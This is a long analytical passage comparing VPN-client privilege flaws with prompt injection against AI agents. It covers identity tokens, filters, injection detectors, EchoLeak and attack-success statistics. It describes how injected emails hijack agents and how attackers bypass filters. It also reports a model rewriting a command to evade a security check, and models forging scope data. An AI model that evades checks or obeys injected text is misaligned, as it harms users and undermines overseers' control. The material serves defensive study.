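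Caller authentication is more effective for the Inspector than it was for Cato. A malicious website can't take over the Inspector's interface or read its token, so the proxy can reliably keep it out. A hostile program already running under the developer's account might get the token, but it would gain little from the proxy because it already has the developer's rights, whereas it could use a VPN helper to take control of the whole machine.

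The error kept appearing in 2026. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, automatically started a local server that ran commands with the user's rights and required no authentication. Any local process or website could use it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), published on 12 January. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8, and version 1.0.216 fixes it. OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026), published on 16 January, scores a flaw in MCPJam inspector, another tool for MCP developers, at 9.8. That flaw let an attacker run code by sending a request to an exposed address.

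The project board in Cline, a popular coding assistant, uses a local server. Researchers at Oasis Security found that three of the server's connection points checked neither the caller nor the origin. Any website a developer visited could therefore copy data from the workspace, put commands into the agent's terminal or stop the agent's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* dates the technical analysis to 7 May and gives the flaw a score of 9.7. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46409* (2026) described a similar gap in OpenYak, an agent runtime for desktop computers. OpenYak's developers closed the gap in version 1.1.3.

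OpenClaw, the local agent whose advisories Zhang and colleagues counted, required a password or a long random token for access to its gateway, which passes commands to connected devices. However, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* traces a flaw to the assumption that local access is inherently trustworthy. New devices normally had to wait for the user's confirmation, but the gateway silently approved any that connected from the same computer (The Hacker News, 2026). A website could make such a connection through the user's browser. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 26 February, less than 24 hours after Oasis told them about the flaw.

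OpenClaw had relied on where a connection came from instead of who sent it. The VPN helpers of 2018 also relied on location, since only programs on the same Mac could contact them. Lumelsky also criticises projects that leave authentication off and warn users in the documentation to run the software only on trusted networks. Such a warning works only if users read it, and even a careful reader might not realise that opening a website could expose a server on their own computer.

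### What agent identities and delegated tokens establish

These flaws let an outsider contact an agent's software directly. Even after developers fix them, an outsider can still write something the agent will read.

A company can let an agent use its services by giving it the user's own password or key, but the services then can't tell the agent from the user. Agent identity schemes give each agent its own credential. A delegated token, or on-behalf-of token, also records which user the agent is acting for and what the agent may do, known as its scope. The identity provider, the service that handles logins, signs and issues this token, which is usually short-lived. When the agent asks a payment service to send money, the service verifies the signature and expiry date, reads which user the agent is acting for, and checks whether the scope allows the call. If the agent hands work to a second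 agent, a further token can preserve the record of who delegated to whom.

Standards groups are developing these ideas. *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary in SC Media, describes a framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published on 17 April. Nik Kale, the engineer who wrote the commentary, belongs to the coalition. The framework combines delegated tokens, signed descriptions of agents, and authorisation that continues after login. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, covers agents that work across organisations.

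Such tokens would help with part of the invoice example, where the first agent didn't pass on the user's read-only limit. If that agent's token had covered only reading, and the second agent could obtain nothing wider from it, the payment service would have refused. But suppose the user has properly given a single agent permission both to read mail and to pay bills. A stranger's email then leads it to pay the stranger. The table applies the kinds of check that SC Media lists to this payment:

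| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Authentication | The user's agent sent the call |
| Authorisation by scope | The agent may make payments from this account |
| Delegation | The agent is acting for this user |
| Continuous context | Nothing that would cancel the permission has changed since login |

All four checks return correct results, but the money still goes to the stranger because none of them tests whether the user wanted this payment. In SC Media's own example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF that contains hidden instructions, and the agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and starts a password reset. The user asked for neither action, yet every credential is narrow and short-lived and every call passes validation.

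A token identifies the agent, so it can't reveal the stranger's influence, which enters earlier, when the model reads the email. Caller authentication adds even less inside the agent. It would only confirm that the tool call came from the agent's own model, which is already known and is true of good and bad calls alike.

The Cato service was in a similar position. It correctly identified the program making the request, but someone without that program's authority was controlling it. Laise had to interfere with a running program to do this, which Cato or Microsoft could make harder. The stranger only has to send an email to an agent whose job includes reading email. That attack can work even if the agent's code is intact and its keys are safe, so protecting the process from tampering doesn't address it.

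SC Media proposes that the tool compare each call with a signed record of the user's original request, a form of per-call authorisation.

### Why agents still need identities

The SC Media commentary describes controls on identity and controls on intent as complementary, with neither sufficient alone. Identity controls are needed partly because other checks depend on them. A payment service can't apply a rule about what joe's agent may spend until it has identified the caller as joe's agent. The identity also has to be hard to forge, even for the agent's own model, since models in the hotel experiments by Baig and colleagues sometimes forged their scope information. A signed token prevents this if the model can neither alter it nor obtain another.

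Identifying the agent also helps after something has gone wrong. If an agent uses joe's password, the payment service's log shows that joe sent the money, and joe may have trouble proving otherwise. With a delegated token, the log can show that a particular agent sent it on joe's behalf, and which other agents were involved. Investigators can then look for other payments by the same agent, or check other people's copies of the agent for the same fault. They could trace the payment to the email that prompted it only if the runtime also recorded provenance.

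Revoking a credential (cancelling it before it expires) is also easier, because the company can cut off a misbehaving agent without locking joe out of his own accounts. A short-lived token limits the damage if nobody notices the problem, but neither measure recovers money already lost.

Records of which program made a request are less useful after an attacker has exploited a VPN helper, because someone with SYSTEM or root rights can usually change the logs and credentials stored on that computer. But when an agent sends a payment or changes a customer's address, the company that runs the service has its own record, which an attacker who has influenced only the agent normally can't erase.

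## Checking what the request contains

A VPN helper that has identified the calling program still has to check whether it should carry out the request. This is easy if the only possible requests are "connect" and "disconnect", but much harder if a request can contain a whole file of instructions in a language that the helper's developers didn't design. In 2018, researchers found that the Windows clients of NordVPN and ProtonVPN had this problem, and that both companies' first attempts to fix it had failed.

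### A configuration file that could start programs

OpenVPN reads its settings from a configuration file, a text file that lists options such as the server's address and the type of encryption. A few options make OpenVPN run a script or load a plugin, a piece of extra code. These options let an administrator automate tasks when the tunnel comes up, and they do little harm if OpenVPN has only the rights of the person who wrote the file.

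In these two clients, however, the privileged service ran OpenVPN with system rights, so anyone who could alter the file could run any program with full control of the machine. Fabius Watson of VerSprite discovered the flaw, CVE-2018-10169, in March 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *VPN Firms Release New Patches for Privilege Escalation Flaw*. Both VPN companies released patches in April. VerSprite also reported the IPVanish flaw that spring.

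The patches kept the design and added a deny-list, a filter that rejects known bad content and lets the rest through. Cisco Talos' *NordVPN VPN client connect privilege escalation vulnerability* (2018) explains that the service now read the file before starting OpenVPN and rejected it if any entry began with one of four option names connected with running code. Cisco Talos' *ProtonVPN VPN client connect privilege escalation vulnerability* (2018) lists the same code for ProtonVPN. To catch simple disguises, the developers made the filter ignore capitalisation and extra spaces around an option's name.

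Paul Rascagneres of Cisco Talos then read the source code of OpenVPN's parser, the part of the program that breaks the file's text into options and values. He found that it accepted the forbidden names in a form that the filter didn't recognise. The filter let through a line written that way, and OpenVPN then treated it as an instruction to run a program. Talos told both companies on 5 July. The new flaws became CVE-2018-3952 for NordVPN and CVE-2018-4010 for ProtonVPN, each with a severity score of 8.8.

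Cisco Talos describes the four option names on the deny-list as covering every way to run code through OpenVPN. If that is right, the list was complete, and the filter failed because it and OpenVPN parsed the same text differently. The usual objection to deny-lists, which Hardy made about a ban on writing to BILL, is that they leave something out, so it would not apply here. The filter contained a small, partial copy of OpenVPN's grammar, and to be safe, that copy had to agree with the original on every possible file, including strange ones that only an attacker would write. A later change to OpenVPN's parser could also have broken that agreement, even if neither VPN company changed the filter.

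### Taking the file out of the user's hands

NordVPN released its second patch on 8 August and ProtonVPN released its own on 3 September, four days before Talos published the details. Both companies removed the user's control over the file rather than extending the filter to catch the form it had missed. ProtonVPN moved the file to the installation folder, where standard users can't change anything, and NordVPN began generating it from a fixed template that they can't edit.

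Both companies also played down the danger. Markuson (2018), in *NordVPN is immune to the latest privilege escalation vulnerability*, pointed out that the fix came before the publicity and that an attacker already needed access to the computer, for example through a guest account or malware. NordVPN's statement to SecurityWeek went further and said that the attacker needed physical access, which Markuson's mention of malware contradicts. ProtonVPN told SecurityWeek that its fix "should eliminate all bugs of this nature". That is a reasonable claim about this route, since an ordinary user's text no longer reaches OpenVPN's parser with system rights. The protection lasts as long as the folder's permissions stay in place, and Windows checks them on every attempt to write there.

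The two repairs work for a similar reason. A filter on an expressive language has to recognise every harmful message the language allows and read each message exactly as the receiving program will. A narrow language has few harmful messages, or none. Suppose the interface can send only a country name and a choice between two protocols. The helper can check both values against a short list, and an attacker who takes over the interface can only make choices the user could have made. This works only if the values really are limited, because a template that accepts free text in one field can bring back the original problem.

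This makes the client less flexible, because customers can no longer use it to make OpenVPN run a script. Few people who buy a VPN subscription will miss that. Baig and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they removed the hotel identifier from their agent's tools.

Privileged services still accept such files from ordinary users, as Cato's did in 2026 with the routing file that Laise used.

### Filters for text that a model reads

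A tool call has named fields, so a developer can limit what it can express and check the values in it. The text that an agent reads is harder to restrict. An agent that summarises email, for example, has to accept whatever strangers write, in any language and at any length. The developer can't give those strangers a template, and no short list of option names covers the text that could make a model act. Developers have therefore mostly tried to filter the text or to make the model less responsive to instructions in it.

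An injection detector inspects text before the agent acts on it. Anthropic runs detectors it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products, where they examine tool results and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Another approach marks the text to help the model tell which parts are data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the original task.

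Developers can also train the model to resist attacks by generating them and rewarding the model for ignoring them. The quality of this training depends on the quality of the attacks, and human testers can't produce enough good ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to find such attacks automatically, so that OpenAI could fix weaknesses before releasing its other models widely.

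In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advised developers to be wary of deny-lists for prompts and any other defence that works by blocking known bad content. A filter can look for a familiar phrase that tells a model to disregard its instructions, but an attacker can reword it in endless ways. The post is more favourable to marking, which can make injection harder, and recommends distrusting any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. It describes detection, marking and training as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

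A modern detector is much better than the NordVPN filter because it can recognise paraphrases that no keyword list contains. It still has the weakness that Rascagneres exploited, because the detector and the agent's model process the text separately and an attacker can look for a message that they treat differently. NordVPN could in principle have closed its gap by having the filter use OpenVPN's own parser, whose source code is public. A language model has no fixed grammar that determines which sentences work as instructions. That depends on the model, the task, the surrounding text and partly on chance, so nobody can list the cases in which the detector and the model will disagree. Using a copy of the agent's model as the detector wouldn't remove the disagreements either, because the copy would be doing a different task with different text around it.

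The mismatch can appear without any attacker. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case from its monitoring of agents used by its own staff. A faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands, which record changes to code, and the model rewrote a routine command specifically to avoid detection by the check. A separate classifier, which examines tool calls before they run, blocked the rewritten command. Such attempts to get around faulty checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But a VPN interface never searches for a gap in its helper's filter unless someone has tampered with it, and here the model, acting as the front end, found one while trying to finish an ordinary job.

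### How often injections succeed

Published figures for these defences may overstate how well they work. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations.

The most detailed recent figures are in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's published report on the model's tests, dated 1 September 2026. It gives results for several kinds of agent, including those that write code, browse the web, or operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The last column of the table covers Anthropic's injection probes and, for browsing, also the tool-call classifier.

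| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Fixed set of attacks, mixed tasks | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, strongest adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
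| Web browsing, attacks prepared on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The fixed set comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It contains 1,804 attacks that worked across several models. Claude models resisted them much better than competitors did. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

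In the coding test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The results partly reflect a different model, because Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against hacking had made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

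Opus 4.8, the fallback model, also answered many of the coding requests in the test with fixed attacks. The attacks succeeded against it once in 1,653 runs, whereas the adaptive attacker must have succeeded in almost nine out of ten. The scenarios differed, but a gap that large suggests that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a model will do against an attacker who can practise. OpenAI makes a related point in its GPT-Red announcement, reporting that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

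Anthropic calls the stronger coding test a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacker practised on the exact scenarios it would face and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and risks detection by trying repeatedly. Anthropic's description is fair, although an attacker who targets a popular product can buy a copy and practise on it.

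Later figures are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the new model is worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in themselves. Defences that depend on marking are harder to apply to such text because it arrives inside the user's own message.

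On 7 October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the first figure counts single attempts, nearly 3% of the indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their figures don't show which company's model is safer. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but a single working attack shows that a model isn't immune.

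These numbers go out of date quickly. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. Fable 5.1's rate in September was 0.07%, and Anthropic had replaced that model by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The trend is clearly good, even if the attackers in the two tests weren't identical.

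### Whether a lower rate is worth having

A defence can be useful without being perfect, and the coding test supports this up to a point. Anthropic's probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. That is a large improvement for someone who receives one malicious email from an attacker who then gives up. But the probes would have made little difference to a persistent attacker, since the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

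A simple calculation shows how a small rate accumulates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the fixed attacks, the chance of at least one success is about 1.5% after 15 attempts, 18% after 200 and 63% after 1,000. A filter that halves the single-attempt rate roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. That helps most when attempts are expensive, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

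Real attempts aren't independent, because the result of one helps predict the next. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that a rate of 17.8% would pass 78% by the eighth attempt, but in the test VentureBeat reported, the cumulative rate was only 78.6% by the 200th. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating an attack on a hard one added little. The formula overestimated the risk in that test, but it can also underestimate it when an attacker learns from each failure and improves the next attempt.

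Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would hijack one agent on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all thousand agents use the same model and detector, an email that hijacks one will probably hijack many. Most such emails would then fail, but an occasional one would hijack hundreds of agents on the same day, a risk that the average rate doesn't show.

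Combining defences has the same difficulty. If a detector missed one attack in five regardless of the attack, adding it would cut any model's attack success rate by four-fifths. In the coding test, the probes had about that effect on Opus 5, lowering its rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted much better on its own, but the probes lowered its rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Multiplying Sonnet 5's original rate by a one-in-five miss rate would have predicted about 4%. Most of the attacks that could fool Sonnet 5 apparently got past the probes as well.

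The VPN filter offered no such gradual benefit. Once attackers knew the form it missed, the attack worked every time, and they could find that form by studying a copy of the client at home, where neither company would see the failed attempts. Failed attacks on a live agent, by contrast, leave traces its operator can record. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and investigating failed tool calls, which may be the early stages of an attack. A detector that blocks most injections is therefore worth more if somebody reviews the blocked attempts and can cut off their source before one succeeds.

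How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. David C argues that filtering can't keep all malicious text away from the model, so developers should concentrate on ordinary code that limits the system's actions. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, he argues, the system may be a poor use for a language model. An occasional hijacking is tolerable in an agent that drafts replies for its user to read. If an agent can pay a new account without approval, an attack success rate of 0.1% may be too high, because the attacker needs only one payment to go through.

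## Requests shaped by content from outside

A VPN helper can receive a harmful request even when the caller is genuine, nobody has tampered with the interface and the user wants only to connect. Much of what the client asks the helper to do comes from the VPN server. The server commonly supplies the client's address, the rules for which traffic goes through the tunnel and the DNS servers to use, and some clients also download files from it. If the server is hostile, or an attacker can imitate it, the client passes the attacker's choices to the helper as if they were the user's.

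Indirect prompt injection puts an agent in a similar position, because the model turns a stranger's text into tool calls that the runtime carries out with the user's authority.

### Settings chosen by the server

In OpenVPN's Windows design, a process running under the user's account talks to the VPN server and asks the privileged helper to change the DNS settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-13379* describes a flaw in the helper that remote attackers could trigger with a crafted search domain. A search domain is an ending that the computer adds to short names, so that an employee can type "wiki" instead of the full address of the company's wiki. The crafted domain could crash the helper or leave the computer with the wrong DNS settings after the VPN disconnected.

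According to *github OpenVPN/openvpn v2.7.5*, a copy of the release notes for the fixed version, the problem arose only with specific combinations of the VPN's DNS entries and the computer's existing ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-13379* (2026) gives it a medium severity score of 5.1. But better caller authentication wouldn't have prevented the problem, since in this design the helper itself starts the process that sends it requests.

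A flaw from October 2025 was more dangerous. OpenVPN describes the attacker as a malicious server that the client trusts. Such a server could write its DNS settings so that the client's computer ran part of the text as a command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10680* (2025) scores the flaw 8.8 and specifies that the server is authenticated, so the client had correctly identified it. Few people were at risk because the flaw affected only test versions of OpenVPN 2.7.

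OpenVPN's developers fixed the flaw by making the program check the DNS text before using it. The check is reliable because domain names have a strict form, so a program can reject any name containing a disallowed character without considering who wrote it or why. Developers of an agent that reads email have no equivalent test for the text of a message.

### Files that a root component unpacks

SonicWall's NetExtender is a VPN client that employees use to reach a company network. stack.watch's *SonicWall NetExtender* (25 August 2026) covers CVE-2026-66152, a path traversal flaw in the Linux client's archive extractor. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the extractor uses that name to decide where to put the file. In a path traversal flaw, the name can point outside the intended folder. NetExtender's extractor wrote files as root, so a harmful archive could place a file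 anywhere on the system.

In NetExtender, the extractor used root's rights to write a file whose name was chosen by whoever made the archive. Hardy's compiler made much the same mistake when it used its own rights to write to a file that a customer had named. That customer had an account at Tymshare, whereas stack.watch lists the NetExtender attack as one that works over the network and requires no existing privileges, although the user has to take some action.

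CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66152* (2026) identifies the archive as one from OPSWAT, a company whose software checks whether a computer meets an organisation's security rules. It doesn't specify how a harmful archive would reach the client. The attack works over a network and needs the user's involvement, which suggests that the archive would most likely come from a VPN server the user connects to. TWCERT/CC's *SonicWall NetExtender Linux Contains a Critical Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (2026), an alert from Taiwan's computer emergency team, scores the flaw 8.8 and tells users to install version 10.3.6. stack.watch records no known exploitation.

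SonicWall fixed a second flaw, CVE-2026-66153, at the same time. The client's automatic upgrade handled temporary files insecurely, so an attacker could use links to redirect where the privileged service read or wrote (Cyber Security News, 2026). The attack is hard to carry out and requires an existing account on the computer, so the flaw has a lower score of 7.0. Both flaws can lead a root process to use the wrong file, but an outsider with no other access to the machine can exploit only the first.

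NetExtender's Windows client had a comparable problem two years earlier. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-29014* (2024), an attacker could run code when the client processed an update to its EPC component, which checks a computer's security before it joins the network. stack.watch's *Arbitrary Code Exec in SonicWall SMA100 NetExtender &lt;10.2.339 Windows Client* (2024) rates this as a difficult network attack that again requires user involvement. SonicWall's description doesn't specify the source of the harmful update either, but a hostile server would fit.

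A company has good reasons to send such files to its employees' computers. SonicWall therefore had to make the client handle files from outside safely instead of refusing them all.

### Clients that could end up with the wrong server

A client can also reduce its exposure by checking that it is connecting to the right server. Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, another corporate VPN client, failed to do this. The company's *CVE-2024-5921 GlobalProtect App* explains that the app didn't check certificates properly, so an attacker could connect it to a server of their choice. The attacker could be an ordinary user of the computer or someone on the same subnet (a section of a local network).

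The server could then have a root certificate installed on the computer. A root certificate belongs to an authority that the computer trusts to vouch for others, so anything signed under it looks legitimate. The attacker could next install malicious software signed under the new certificate. A signature check would work as its developers intended but still accept the software, because the attacker had changed the list of authorities the check relied on.

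INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5921* (2024) scores the flaw 8.8 on version 3 of the CVSS scale and 7.1 on version 4. Palo Alto Networks fixed it on Windows and macOS in version 6.3.2 of the app. Checking the certificate properly stops an attacker on the café's network, but as the OpenVPN flaw shows, it does not protect against a company server that is itself malicious or compromised.

Tailscale makes a VPN that links a person's or company's own devices, and a coordination server sends each device its settings. Tailscale's security bulletin *TS-2022-004* (21 November 2022) gives a critical rating to a flaw that let a malicious website reconfigure the client's background service on Windows. The flaw combined a missing check on who sent a request with too much trust in a server.

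Tailscale's interface and service communicated through a local network connection that the browser could also reach. A browser normally keeps a website's code away from other sites and services. In DNS rebinding, a website's owner gets around this by changing the address that the site's name refers to. The browser then sends requests to the user's own computer while still treating them as requests to the website. Tailscale's service accepted these requests because it didn't check which name they were addressed to.

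The website could use this access to replace the coordination server with one that the attacker controlled. According to GitLab's advisory database, the new server could then send programs to the client and run code on the computer. The first error resembles the one in Anthropic's MCP Inspector, which also let a website send commands to a local service. The second is similar to the other VPN flaws here, because the client carried out what its coordination server sent even after an attacker had replaced that server.

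Tailscale fixed the problem in version 1.32.3 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The attack only required the user to visit a website, so far more people could have exploited this flaw than the others.

### EchoLeak, an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed an attack on it called EchoLeak. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it along with the company's own material, and the model could follow the email's instructions.

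Copilot had permission to read whatever the employee could read. The email's sender had no such permission, but could get the model to put confidential information into a web address that the application then contacted automatically, which sent the information out of the company. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, and Aim Labs worded its email to get past it.

Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack was possible, but there is no known theft. Researchers likewise reported most of the VPN flaws before anyone was known to have used them.

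Microsoft could deploy its fix more easily than SonicWall because it could protect every Copilot customer at once, whereas each NetExtender user has to install the new version. But SonicWall can stop an extractor from writing outside its folder, and if the developers wrote that check correctly, no later archive will get past it. Although Microsoft could close the route by which the information left, Copilot still has to read mail from strangers to do its job, so another email might get information out by a different route.

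### Binance's internal AI tool

An AI tool also played a part in one of the largest thefts on record, in which attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance published an account of the theft five days later, and Muncaster (2026) gives the fullest summary of it in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they invited a second engineer to interviews for a job that didn't exist and gave him a coding assignment that installed malware on his work computer.

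On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to access an internal AI tool, which helped them take over two wallet engineers' computers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets began sending out money. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

Reports differ on how much the tool mattered. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by stating that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but its later details don't support this. They describe the tool as a way to reach two wallet developers' systems, and attribute the theft itself to stolen credentials and a script. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the same sequence.

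Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. Every other step was familiar, he says, and "none of it required a model." He also calls it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

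It is also unclear whether this was a prompt injection, because Muncaster's summary doesn't cover what the attackers sent to the tool or whether a model followed text that it should have ignored. The attackers may have used the tool as the second engineer, with whatever rights it gave him. In that case the closest VPN parallel is Cato's Windows client, where the service recognised a genuine program that somebody else was directing. Binance's decision to rebuild the access controls suggests that the tool could do too much for whoever was using it, but companies often replace everything an attacker has touched.

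The theft is therefore weak evidence about models that obey text from strangers. It is better evidence that an internal tool with access to several people's computers is a worthwhile target for attackers. The advertisement and the coding assignment were the outside content that clearly deceived someone, and both deceived people rather than models.

North Korea has rejected the FBI's claim that one of its hacking groups carried out the theft, but that dispute doesn't affect what the case suggests about the tool.

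### How many outsiders can reach the privileged part

The easiest way to compare the VPN and agent cases is to count the outside parties whose content can reach the privileged part, directly or through the front end.

| Case | Whose content could reach the privileged part | What that party could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVPN test versions, 2025 | The operator of an authenticated VPN server | Commands run on the user's computer |
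| OpenVPN's Windows helper, 2026 | Probably the operator of the VPN server | Lasting damage to DNS settings, or a crash |
| NetExtender for Linux, first flaw | Probably the operator of a VPN server | Files written anywhere as root |
| GlobalProtect | Anyone on the same subnet, or a user of the computer | Malicious certificates and software |
| Tailscale for Windows | The owner of any website the user visited | Code run on the user's computer |
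| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anyone who could email the employee | Information the employee could read |
| Binance's AI tool | Someone in control of an employee's computer, as far as is known | Access to two more engineers' computers |

For most of the VPN flaws, few parties can supply the outside content that shapes a request. Joe's company laptop may connect to a single server that his employer runs. A customer of a commercial VPN service can choose among many servers, but one company usually operates them all. GlobalProtect's flaw also let anyone on the local network supply content, perhaps a few dozen people in a café.

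A flaw in Tailscale let the owner of any website the user visited configure the VPN. This access was accidental and no user needed it, so the developers could remove it without losing a useful feature. Copilot, by contrast, reads strangers' email because employees want it to, and Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not change how many people can send text to the model.

The Binance tool is an exception to this pattern because, according to the published facts, the attackers had to control an employee's computer before they could use it, much like an attacker targeting a VPN helper. An agent that takes instructions only from staff and reads only internal documents has far fewer potential attackers than one connected to an inbox.

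Risk depends on how often attacks succeed as well as on how many people can reach the privileged part. An exploit for a VPN client flaw usually works whenever its conditions are met, whereas most injected instructions fail to hijack a model. Suppose, using invented figures, that joe's VPN server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning hostile each year and that the exploit then always works. His yearly risk from the server is 0.01%. If his agent also receives 20 malicious emails a year, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of hijacking it, his yearly risk from email is about 2%. That is roughly 200 times the risk from the server, even though almost every email fails.

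A successful attack on the VPN flaw may, however, do far more harm than one on the agent. A hostile server that gains root on joe's laptop can read everything on it and keep that access. A stranger who hijacks an agent that only drafts replies may achieve very little. In this example, the VPN flaw would be the greater danger only if a successful attack on it did more than 200 times as much damage as one on the agent. That is plausible if the agent only drafts replies, but much less so if it can pay invoices.

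Developers can limit who can send content to some agents. An agent that pays invoices could read mail only from approved suppliers, which would cut the possible senders from anyone with an email account to perhaps a few dozen companies. This is similar to a VPN client checking the server's certificate, and it has the same weakness. A thief who takes over a supplier's mailbox becomes a trusted but malicious sender, like the server in the OpenVPN flaw.

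Many agents can't work under even that restriction. A customer-service agent has to answer people it has never dealt with, and a browsing agent is useful because it can open unfamiliar pages. Their developers have to assume that hostile text will reach the model, so some defences use provenance to limit what such text can influence.

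## Authorising each tool call with its actual values

Suppose an online shop gives an agent a tool for changing its payout account, the bank account where a payment company sends the shop's takings. The agent reads an email claiming the finance team has moved to another bank, and the model returns a call to the tool with the account number from the email. The number has the right length and format, but nobody at the shop has approved it.

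Caller authentication doesn't help, since the call really does come from the shop's own agent. The runtime could apply three other checks:

- Capability gating controls which tools the agent can call. The call passes, because the shop gave the agent this tool on purpose.
- A format check tests whether each value has the right type and shape. The call passes again, because the thief's account number is a real one.
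- Per-call authorisation means deciding whether this particular call, with these values, for this user, is allowed. The runtime compares the number with a list of accounts that the shop has approved, doesn't find it, and refuses the call.

A VPN helper can have the same gap. If its function for adding routes checks only that the address is valid, the helper will also add a route that sends joe's traffic through an attacker's computer.

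### What three agent toolkits check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of whether common software for building agents includes per-call authorisation. The audit examined LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for building agent runtimes, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He checked whether, after the model produces a tool call, the software compares the call's actual values with a policy before running the tool, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong with the comparison. Engineers call a check that refuses on error "fail-closed".

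He answered the question by reading public source code, and recorded each project's exact version so that others can check the same lines. He didn't test any live service. All of the products control access to capabilities, but none checks a tool call's actual values by default.

LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks the format of the values, and runs the tool. A developer can attach code that observes each call, but the framework doesn't block a call based on what that code returns. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the requested name exists. If none does, it sends the model an error message and doesn't treat the mistake as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions the agent may take and restrict what the agent's Stripe key can do. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

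This finding is about defaults and doesn't show that any particular product is open to attack. Mellafe Zuvic reports no specific vulnerability, and he didn't audit Stripe's servers, which may run further checks. Developers can add the missing check themselves, but it is as easy to overlook as the caller check in a VPN helper.

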